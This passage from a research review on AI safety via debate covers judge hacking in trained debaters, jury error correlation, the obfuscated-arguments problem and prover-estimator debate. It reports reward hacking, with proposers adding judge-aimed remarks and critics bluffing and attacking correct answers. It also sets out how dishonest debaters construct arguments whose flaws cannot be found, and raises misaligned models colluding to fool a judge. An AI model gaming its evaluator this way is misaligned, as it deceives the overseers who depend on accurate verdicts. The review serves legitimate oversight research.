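Arnesen, Rein and Michael removed that ambiguity in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They tuned GPT-4-Turbo on verdicts from earlier debate experiments, then kept it as the judge while they trained the debaters. The debaters, based on the much smaller Llama 3 8B, argued against copies of themselves and were trained to produce speeches that raised the judge's confidence in their side. Training them made the judge four percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to persuade the judge produced no such improvement.

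Much of debate's lead over consultancy came from the judge hearing both sides. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge a case for each answer, written by consultants who could not see each other's arguments, most of the gap with debate disappeared. But the judge still did not become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. The judge also could not read the stories, and the debaters were assigned the answers they defended, so trained debaters may have helped mainly by choosing better quotations.

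### Training on mathematics with a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a harder test in 2026, in which nothing was hidden from the judge and the debaters were not assigned answers. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. They did not train the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the test problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

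In the one-player version, the model proposes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The model's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic, which reads the solution and argues against it before the judge votes. The critic's reward is 1 − r. Only a third version uses the true answers in training, to estimate how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

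In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say that only the proposer's first answer matters after training, so they accept that the critic may sometimes lie. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth of the case.

### How to measure judge hacking

When a model exploits the judge, its reward rises while the judge gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues track the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and TN and FN the numbers of wrong and right answers that it rejects. Then:

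MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

For example, suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right. At first, the judge accepts 63 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.69. Later, the model still gets 70 right, but the judge accepts 68 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. The model's acceptance rate rises from 69% to 92%, while the MCC falls to 0.29. The MCC also falls if a critic talks the judge into rejecting right answers, so it can reveal both kinds of exploitation.

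A falling MCC doesn't prove exploitation, because a model that improves may make mistakes that are harder to spot. But there was other evidence of exploitation in the one-player runs. The reward kept rising after the model's accuracy had started to fall. The model also learned to add remarks aimed at the judge that had nothing to do with the mathematics, and one such tactic appeared about 90% of the time before training was a third complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

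With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer and the model's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| What determines the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

Accuracy was 72.6% with the one-player version, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% with training on true answers. Debate therefore recovered 2.1 points, or about 45%, of the 4.7-point gap between the one-player version and training on true answers.

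The 45% is imprecise because it depends on the 77.3%, which comes from a single training run. The share recovered would have been 57% if that run had peaked one point lower and 37% if it had peaked one point higher. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than the one-player peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

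The researchers reasonably consider the lack of a later decline more important than the two points. The table shows each version at its best point in training, which they could identify only because they had the true answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop one-player training and could easily train for too long.

Some of debate's stability may come from slower training. For the debate runs, the team cut the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, to a quarter, and only half of each batch of examples trained the proposer. The main comparison doesn't include a one-player run slowed in the same way. However, when the team paired proposers and critics from different stages of one debate run, neither side seemed to improve much after about 40% of the training. This suggests that debate training had settled and was not just progressing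 more slowly.

A second experiment adds evidence that the exchange itself matters. The team weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The judge's performance dropped most with no critic, less with one, and least when the proposer could also reply to the critic. With that reply, the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had in debates judged by the stronger model. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, the extra reply had not helped.

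Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to compare two solutions sped up judge hacking, and making the proposer set out its work in short numbered steps lowered the proposer's peak accuracy.

### The critic's word limit

Debate did this well only after the researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words, while leaving the critic's private reasoning unrestricted. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards longer arguments. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the players.

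The limits did not make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. When the judge was weaker, the critic mostly bluffed.

Another result suggests why bluffing works. The team used true answers to train one critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this fairly well. They rewarded another critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. Recognizing correct solutions was therefore easier to learn than convincing this judge of the truth. This is a problem for debate, which requires that a debater who spots an error can convince the judge of it.

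The word limit could be ordinary engineering or an assumption added to rescue debate from a failed test. One reason to see it as engineering is that debates have always had rules, and statements were already short in the 2018 proposal. The limit can also be set without knowing which answers are right, and training went similarly with all three lengths, so it didn't need fine adjustment. Even without an answer key, a developer would suspect a problem if the critic won almost every debate.

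But the limit deals with only one weakness of one judge. At 150 words, the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, and a more capable critic might need fewer words to mislead the judge. The limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error, which is the kind debate is supposed to help with.

The limit is reasonable engineering, but it weakens the conclusion. The results show that competition between debaters can be enough to keep a judge accurate once the designers have blocked the easiest way to fool the judge, not that competition is enough by itself. If the limit is more than a fix for this one experiment, it should also work on new tasks and with stronger models, without anyone adjusting it after seeing the answers. It will look much more like an ad hoc way to save debate from a failed test if every new setting needs another restriction.

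### Two less favourable experiments

In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems from MATH, an older and easier set of competition questions. The proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

A proposer can improve while the judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose a hostile critic persuades the judge to reject 90% of right solutions and 98% of wrong ones. A right solution is still five times as likely as a wrong one to be accepted, so the proposer can keep learning until that difference disappears.

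Kenton and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3 could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the solutions were easy to judge, so there was little left to learn. They think this is why the Wells team handicapped the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The problems Kenton and colleagues used left room for improvement in both solving and criticising.

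The Wells results support only part of this explanation. One judge, a copy of the untrained debater, was almost perfect at first, as Kenton and colleagues say. But the critic's exploitation began sooner and went further with a much weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, so easy judging can't be the whole explanation.

Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate, in which the critic gains only when the judge rejects the solution and also has the last word. The main DeepMind debates had the same two rules, and the critic exploited the judge until the team limited it to 150 words. The Wells critics could write up to 768 tokens per turn, several times as much. The word limit may therefore explain more of the difference between the results than the problems do. However, the Wells results come from a single random seed, and separating the explanations would require changing one factor at a time.

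In a 2026 study, the research group Arcadia Alignment questioned whether the critic needs training at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in programming, abstract reasoning and formal proof, and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model scored every pair. Instead of using reinforcement learning, which takes more compute, the researchers imitated training by favouring the solutions or critiques that scored best, much as Khan and colleagues had selected persuasive drafts. For example, taking the best of ten random draws raises the top-scoring solution's chance of selection from 2% to 18%.

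On the programming problems, selecting solutions to please the judge made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy, so an ordinary critic was about as useful as one optimised to win. Adding a rebuttal helped with programming and abstract reasoning but reduced accuracy on formal proofs.

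If the same were true of real training, debate would lose much of its rationale, since the opponent is supposed to improve along with the proposer. Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest otherwise, since debate did no better than one-player training when the critic did not learn. Both findings could be right, because reinforcement learning can teach a model a trick that works on every problem, and an untrained critic may be unable to counter it. Choosing the best of ten solutions to one problem can't teach such a trick. Arcadia Alignment calls its evidence on optimising the critic inconclusive, partly because its method would miss a small benefit.

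### Would a jury be harder to exploit?

Developers could use several judges instead of restricting the debaters. Carro and colleagues describe theoretical work by Voudouris and others (2026) showing that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. Voudouris and colleagues argue that a diverse jury might reduce this risk.

The argument for using several judges depends on the judges making different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With seven judges, this rises to about 97%. But if they all fall for the same argument, adding more judges doesn't help. Training makes this worse, because it rewards debaters for finding arguments that fool most of the judges. The eight votes in the DeepMind experiment all came from the same model, so combining them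 could average out random errors but not systematic ones.

AI jurors tend to make very similar mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of jurors that were copies of a Qwen3 model, where 1 would mean that they always erred together. Errors were still correlated when juries mixed models from different families.

Voting did not make AI panels significantly more accurate, although it had helped groups of people in the study by Carro and colleagues. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-model panels from 58% to 64%, but these panels differed in their assigned personas as well as their models, so either could explain the gain.

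Those juries judged debaters that nobody had trained to fool them. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model to satisfy three AI judges at once. The panel accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before this training and 73% afterwards, while the model became no more accurate. A fourth judge, not used in the training, accepted 56% of wrong answers before and 85% after, so the model had evidently learned something that worked on AI judges in general.

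One remedy in that study did work. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before assessing the model's, it accepted only about 1% of wrong answers. But this requires a judge who can solve the problem, and the judge in a debate may not be able to.

Human judges have exploitable biases too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 judges (62%) sided with the debater that researchers had set up to benefit from a known bias. Only two of the eight judges who focused on inconsistencies in the debate sided with that debater. Eight judges are too few to show that looking for inconsistencies protects against bias, but researchers could test this by training judges to do it.

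### The fourth crux, and why mathematics is a favourable case

The fourth crux is whether debate still helps the judge after models are trained to win it. The DeepMind experiment is the best evidence that it can, because the judge stayed accurate for much longer with a critic than without one. But unrestricted critics in the same project increasingly won by attacking right answers, which is close to the result that would refute this claim. So far, debate has kept its benefit after training only under restrictions that researchers worked out after seeing it fail.

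The models also began training without any settled tendency to deceive. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, training soon overrode the instruction, but they describe this as a mild test. They also point out that debate works only if both sides try to win. Models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge.

Debate training was much easier to get working on mathematics because the researchers had an answer key. They could see that accuracy had collapsed, change the rules and check that the new ones worked. Someone training a model to write research proposals would have no answer key, and a bad proposal can be much harder to spot than a wrong number. Kenton and colleagues suggest replacing the answer key with a more powerful model that is kept out of the training. This would work only if the stronger model didn't share the judge's weaknesses,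 and the fourth judge in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* shows that keeping a judge out of training doesn't guarantee that.

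## What is the obfuscated-arguments problem, and why does it threaten debate?

In the training experiments, critics won by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, but debate could fail even with a judge who never makes a mistake. If a false argument is long enough, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the flawed step. Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. It is the main threat to the fifth crux, that honest debaters can win with the resources they have.

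### Debates about icebergs

The problem was discovered in debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. These debates had no hidden text, but they did have a capability gap, because the debaters understood the physics and the judges didn't.

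In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, from early 2020, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. They also said that a negative result would ideally be a clearly described problem that showed why debate couldn't work, at least for some kinds of question. Few other statements by proponents are as definite.

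The first debates, in free text, didn't work reliably, even when motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters. One dishonest debater, asked an awkward question about ice of uneven density, pretended not to understand it and asked a question back. The team began changing the rules to block the tactics that worked for dishonest debaters. The table lists the main changes up to the end of 2020.

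| What the dishonest debater could do | What the team changed |
|---|---|
| Dodge questions and steer away from weak points | Each side lists its claims and objections, and the next round covers only one disputed claim |
| Make claims that are true one by one but misleading together | Either side can move the debate to whether the claims support the answer |
| Exploit doubts about what counts as "true" | The judge decides which of two answers is better |
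| Use an ambiguous phrase and settle its meaning later | Cross-examination |
| Keep returning to the same point so that the debate never ends | Debaters pay a small part of their score to choose the next topic |
| Claim to be 99.99% sure when 98% is justified | Scores depend on how accurate the stated probabilities are |

Cross-examination dealt with arguments that relied on an ambiguous term. One such argument was that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air inside it. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but water spills only if the displacement of the ice and air together increases. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step the honest debater attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true.

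Under the new rule, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made the statement. The copy doesn't know which step is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that is false under that meaning. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Experimenters can copy an AI system but not a person, so the team proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

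These rules help an honest debater who knows where the other side's mistake is. For example, it is worth giving something up to choose the next topic if you can then steer the debate to a real error and win. The team had already run into a case where the debater didn't know where the mistake was. Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about how far water would squirt from two pipes. She was sure that without friction the distances had to be equal, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue that one pipe would squirt farther, using Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the error.

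In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that this was a general problem and that they had no fix for it.

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano define an obfuscated argument as one that supports a conclusion both debaters know to be false. A few false steps make it invalid, but it has so many steps that searching for the false ones is hopeless, and neither the honest nor the dishonest debater knows where they are. In AI debate the two sides are usually copies of one model, so if one knew where the flaw was, the other would too.

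Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and the judge has time to check only one. An honest debater who knows which step is false can point to it and win every time, but one who has to guess will find it only 1 time in 100. Even if the judge could check 50 steps, guessing would find the false one only half the time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, likewise says that the opponent can do no better than guess at random.

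Repeatedly dividing the argument in half doesn't help. In the prime-counting example, Bob won because he knew at each of the forty halvings which half had the false count. If only one half were false each time and he had to guess, he would reach the false claim about once in a trillion debates.

The honest debater can truthfully say that each of the 100 steps is 99% likely to be right but that the argument as a whole is wrong. The dishonest debater can reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it.

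Barnes and Christiano show how to build such an argument in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both A and "A implies F". If A is true, the second assertion is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. Exactly one of the two is false, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can then support each assertion with another pair built around a new 50-50 statement, giving four steps, one of them false. After seven rounds there are 128 steps, and each has less than a 1% chance of being the false one.

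The method for constructing these arguments in ordinary language is less exact. The dishonest debater looks for a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right, about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, and typical of what an honest person would say. They repeat this step until they are either defending something true or have collected several false assumptions that nobody has challenged. Barnes and Christiano wrote out arguments of this kind about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, such arguments could be constructed for every physics question they were studying.

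### Why can't the judge distrust long arguments?

An honest debater may need a long argument too. Experts use shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson has no reason to trust, so in a debate they have to spell out the steps they would normally skip. When Barnes and Christiano started writing out honest arguments for comparison, two of the arguments had about 30 steps each before they were half finished. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the final steps, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

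A dishonest opponent can attack this honest argument by claiming that it contains a flaw they can't locate. The judge then sees almost the same thing whether the argument is sound or flawed, a long argument that one side defends and the other disputes. If judges accept long arguments in which nobody can point to a flaw, they will accept some false ones. If they reject such arguments, dishonest debaters can defeat true ones with a vague accusation.

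Spot checks barely help a judge tell whether a long argument is sound. Suppose half of all 100-step arguments are sound and the other half each have one false step. A judge who checks a random step and finds it correct should raise the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%. Even after checking 50 different steps and finding them all correct, the judge should put the probability at only 67%.

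Random checking works better on short arguments, and on arguments whose conclusions hold despite a few errors. If a 100-step argument needed 20 false steps to reach a false conclusion, ten random checks would catch at least one of them about 90% of the time. But Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of either kind.

### How this differs from fooling the judge

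Debate can also fail because the judge is gullible or biased. In the detective-story debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, the researchers told both sides not to invent evidence, so judges who fell for a bias might have done better by weighing the same facts more carefully.

Even a perfectly careful judge can't reliably find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. In the 100-step example, 99 steps are true, so a judge who examines one step will almost always be right to accept it. Better training for judges or a more diverse jury wouldn't change that.

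Michael and colleagues described an inference in which a judge trusts a claim more because the opponent hasn't refuted it. This inference is usually sensible, but it goes wrong when arguments are obfuscated. It works only if the opponent could have found any flaw that existed, and a judge who knows little about the subject may be unable to tell whether the opponent could.

A cautious judge could refuse to decide, and Buhl and colleagues describe obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw. A draw is safer than a wrong verdict, but debate is unusable if it always ends in one. In an April 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Barnes said the team worried about forced draws as much as about dishonest wins.

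### What is left of the complexity result

The 2018 theorem avoids the problem only because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can search a trillion steps and point to the false one. Real debaters can't do that, and Irving and others had already warned that perfect play might be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that a dishonest debater can often deliberately build an argument in ordinary language whose false step is too hard to find, and make it look like honest argument.

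Cross-examination had extended debate's reach from PSPACE, the class in Irving and colleagues' theorem, to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are exponentially long. But Barnes and Christiano write that if the honest debater has only polynomial computing time, judges can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. MA is much like NP, the class a judge can reach with a single adviser, except that the checker may use random numbers and occasionally be wrong. In theory, then, debate under this limit lets a judge reach little more than a single adviser would.

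An opponent could still save the judge work when the debaters can check an argument in full. One reader suggested that both sides write out their whole case in advance, so that each could look for contradictions in the other's. The reply was that this works only when the argument is short enough to write down. The original hope, however, was that debaters could establish a conclusion by exploring a small part of an argument too large to write down.

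### Why it reaches other oversight schemes

Amplification has no dishonest opponent, but like debate, it depends on breaking a question into parts. Suppose a person splits a question into 100 subquestions and an AI answers them all. If one answer is wrong and the AI can't identify which, the combined answer may be false, and training will teach the AI to repeat it. According to a reply in the comments under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a split containing questions the model can't answer. The overseer can't always tell such a split from a good one without going through the whole tree of subquestions.

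In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving said that any scalable oversight method could run into the problem once people can no longer check the results, including constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles. A model may be better at finding evidence for a claim than at finding the counterevidence that should defeat it, and the claim is then accepted by default. He thinks this is likely but not certain. Model-written critiques have the same limit, because a model can't point out flaws it fails to find.

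### How common are such arguments?

The physics debates are weak evidence that people can produce obfuscated arguments. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written some of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that someone could become good at it with practice. This made Barnes pessimistic about debate, but she didn't think the work should necessarily convince others. The team also hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, and a fresh expert might have found some quickly.

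The clearest but least realistic example comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number with two prime factors that nobody has found. A dishonest debater says it has no prime factors below some value X and none above X. A standard test proves that at least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, extends the example to many intervals, at most two of which contain a factor, and the honest debater would have to search them all.

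Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would beat a real judge. The honest debater could explain that failing to find a factor proves little because factoring is known to be hard, whereas a mistake in the proof of the standard test would be much easier to find. Arguments without such an obvious warning sign are more worrying.

A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that those may be rare. The dishonest debater has to spread the doubt over many steps, which is easy with factors but might be hard elsewhere without contradicting themselves. Even partial knowledge of where the flaw is helps the honest debater a great deal. If the honest debater in the 100-step example could narrow the flaw down to ten steps, a judge with time for ten checks would always find it.

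The reply was that mild cases probably occur often. When the task is to find the best of something, a debater may offer its best answer so far while knowing that more work could turn up a better one. An opponent with more computing time can usually win such a debate. Factoring is much worse because a long search may reveal nothing until it succeeds.

Debaters might also learn to find the flaws. Barnes pointed out that debate rewards models for reasoning in ways they can explain, which might help them examine their own knowledge. But it also rewards dishonest debaters for building arguments whose flaws are harder to find. People may not be naturally good at building such arguments, so experiments with human debaters could understate how well a trained model would do it.

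Another suggestion was for the honest debater to start a second debate about whether the argument is suspicious. But the suspicion may come from experience that the judge lacks. Barnes said she might notice that an argument about mechanics used forces where energy would be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. A debater who has solved thousands of problems might recognize a suspicious argument but be unable to prove to the judge that it is suspicious.

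### The missing test with language models

Experiments with language models provide little evidence either way about this problem. Many used QuALITY stories, where a short, genuine quotation can often settle the question. In the tests on code and logic puzzles, a single objection was usually enough to settle it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that when current models argue back and forth, they lose accuracy and the exchange breaks down after a few turns, whereas people can debate for hours. Models that can't sustain a long argument are unlikely to produce a good obfuscated one, so the absence of obfuscated arguments from these experiments doesn't mean that more capable models won't produce them.

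Guan and Hou say in *When Debate Fails* (2026) that earlier experiments with language models had not addressed obfuscation. They trained Llama models with about one billion parameters, using a protocol that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had designed to prevent obfuscation in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). The training didn't produce truthful reasoning. But the experiment doesn't show how often obfuscated arguments arise, because it used questions from QuALITY and mainly measured the models' rewards and the accuracy of their probability estimates. Models this small could also have failed for many reasons other than obfuscation.

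The critique experiments by Saunders and colleagues provide a more relevant clue. Their models sometimes recognised that an answer was bad but couldn't say what was wrong with it. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument is in the same position, although nobody had designed these answers to hide their flaws. Researchers could repeat the comparison with a model trained to write long arguments for false conclusions, on questions where they know which step is false. They would measure how often an equally capable model rejects the conclusion but can't identify the false step.

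## Have later debate protocols solved the obfuscated-arguments problem?

Since 2023, theorists have developed two main ways to protect an honest debater from obfuscated arguments. In doubly-efficient debate, a debater must write out the whole argument, so the opponent can check every step. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent can win without finding the flaw if it gives sensible odds on where the flaw might be. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Irving co-wrote the papers on both protocols.

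### Writing out the whole argument

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2023 protocol, Alice writes down every step that led to her answer. Where a step depends on human judgement, she writes what she predicts a person would say. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person at most one question. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins otherwise.

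*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice has to find the studies, leave out any with clear flaws and combine the rest. Whether a flaw is "clear" is a matter of judgement, so with 500 studies, a person checking her work alone would have to make 500 judgements. In the debate, Bob goes through the 500 studies and the person rules only on the one he disputes.

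If the task takes T steps, the honest debater needs at most a fixed multiple of T log T steps, and the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. These guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The 2023 paper also covers people who don't always give the same answer to the same question. In that case, Alice predicts how likely each answer is, and the judge tests a disputed prediction by asking the question repeatedly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues verified their main theorem for this case in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

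This protocol defeats obfuscation because Bob can read Alice's whole argument. If it has 100 steps and one is false, he checks all 100 and points to the false one. But the argument must be short enough for Alice to write out in steps that a person could check.

Many questions don't meet that condition. An AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow. In principle, it could translate its reasoning into steps people can check with only a polynomial increase in length, but the result can still be far too long. If the translation cubed the number of steps, 10,000 steps would become a trillion. A model might also rely on a rule of thumb learned from its whole training set, and showing that the rule is reliable might take an argument about as long as the training set.

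### Why a shorter version brings the problem back

The natural remedy is for Alice to write the short version and expand only the step that Bob disputes. Suppose the short version has 1,000 steps and each would take another 1,000 to justify to a person. Writing everything out would take a million steps, but expanding one disputed step would bring the total to 2,000.

This lets Alice obfuscate again. If one of the 1,000 steps is false and neither debater can tell which, Bob can't be sure of catching her unless he expands them all, which again takes a million steps.

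*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a possible way for Bob to expose the trick. He makes up a similar question whose answer he secretly knows and asks a fresh copy of Alice. For example, if Alice has claimed to know which ranges don't contain a large number's factors, Bob can multiply two primes and ask the copy about the product. If the copy can't answer, Alice probably didn't know either.

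This only works if Bob can create a convincing question together with its answer, which is itself too hard for some problems based on cryptography. A reader asked why the copy couldn't just say "I don't know". The reply was that this answer could count against Alice only if the two questions were equally hard, and that nobody knew how to make that idea precise enough to be useful.

### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

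In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the protocol so that Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true. Alice, the prover, still makes the argument, and she has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small opening reward, which is larger on average the more Bob agrees with her.
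2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into parts, with an agreed rule for combining them.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the parts, including how likely they are to be true or false together. The rule turns these into a new probability for the whole claim.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses by the same amount.
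5. Alice picks one part, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for that part.
6. Once a part is simple enough, a person decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses the difference between that verdict and Bob's probability, depending on whether she called the direction correctly.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes rise every round so that inconsistencies close to the human verdict carry a larger penalty than those at the start.

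For example, suppose Alice says that a drug works, and everyone agrees that it does if at least two of three studies are sound. All three are sound. The opening reward is at most 0.44, differences in the next round are multiplied by 0.67, and differences from the human verdict count in full, so each stake is 1.5 times the one before.

If Bob is honest, he gives the claim and each study a probability of 100%, and Alice gets only the opening reward of 0.44.

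If Bob lies and gives the claim only 20%, Alice's average opening reward falls to 0.09. She says his number is too low and presents the three studies. Bob can admit that all three are sound, but this raises the claim's probability from 20% to 100%, and Alice gains 0.67 × 0.8, or 0.53.

He can also keep lying by saying there is an 80% chance that two of the studies are flawed, without saying which two. This is consistent with his 20%, so Alice gains nothing in that round. But it means each study has only a 47% chance of being sound. Alice picks one, the person finds it sound, and she again gains 0.53. Either way her total is 0.62, so Bob would have lost less by being honest.

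### Winning without finding the flaw

Now suppose Alice uses a 100-step obfuscated argument with one false step. Bob gives the conclusion a 0% probability of being true and each step 99%. These numbers are consistent, because Bob believes that exactly one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them.

Alice gains nothing on average by picking a step and saying that 99% is too low, because she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other. Bob only has to admit that he doesn't know where the false step is.

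But Bob can give the same numbers when all 100 steps are true. Alice then picks any step, the person confirms it, and she gains 0.01.

| Alice's argument | Bob's strategy | Alice's average total |
|---|---|---|
| True, needs two of three studies | Honest | 0.44 |
| True, needs two of three studies | Says 20% and keeps to it | 0.62 |
| False, needs all 100 steps | Honest: 0% overall, 99% for each step | 0 |
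| True, needs all 100 steps | Dishonest, with the same numbers | 0.01 |

### What the theorem guarantees

A protocol is sound if false claims don't win, and complete if an honest debater can win with true claims. The theorem about prover-estimator debate gives different guarantees for soundness and completeness.

Let R be the reward an honest Alice can count on, which is 0.44 in the example. Soundness here means that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about R times the share of questions she answers correctly. If she is right 90% of the time, she can't average much more than 0.9R, so she has a reason to become more accurate. This holds even if Alice's argument is unstable and full of parts that neither debater can judge.

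Completeness requires that Alice know the correct answer to every part that comes up and that her argument be stable. If both conditions hold, she can earn at least R against any Bob, however much computing power he has.

An argument is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if, when each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. A low ρ means small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. When all three studies are sound, the two-of-three argument has a ρ of 1.5. The 100-step argument has a ρ of 100, because a 1% doubt about each step is enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

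Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but only by a limited factor, which includes the term 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. That term is 512 for three parts but about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split large arguments into a few parts at a time, over many rounds.

The soundness guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because the proof shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him. In the proof, Bob starts with uniform guesses and corrects them whenever Alice could exploit a pattern in his errors. Every correction requires the true answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run the procedure. Reinforcement learning would have to find a similar Bob some other way.

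The proof also constructs Bob from Alice's own abilities. This is reasonable if both are copies of one model, but if Alice were a stronger model with knowledge that Bob lacked, the theorem wouldn't show that he could keep up with her.

The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and co-authored the July 2026 revision.

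### Which true claims does the protocol give up?

Alice can't count on winning with a true claim if every argument she can find for it is unstable. An unstable argument does no harm if she also has a stable one, since training will teach her to use the stable one to win. This limit most clearly affects mathematical proofs, because one false step can ruin the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software such as Lean check the mathematical parts and keeping debate for claims that rest on evidence.

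Code falls in between. If Alice writes a program as one enormous function, it probably contains bugs that neither debater can locate. Bob can give it a low probability of working, and Alice will have trouble showing he is wrong. To win, she has to supply enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if some of them prove little. Programmers would probably welcome this pressure to test their code thoroughly.

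Alice can also lose when she knows a claim is true but can't answer the questions that come up when she breaks it down. For example, a model may translate well because it has seen so much text, but have no separate pieces of evidence for a particular translation.

Many independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but someone has to establish that they are independent. An error in one dataset can undermine ten studies that all reuse it, even though together they look like strong support. Nobody knows how reliably human judges would notice that the studies share a dataset.

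### Should the result change anyone's mind?

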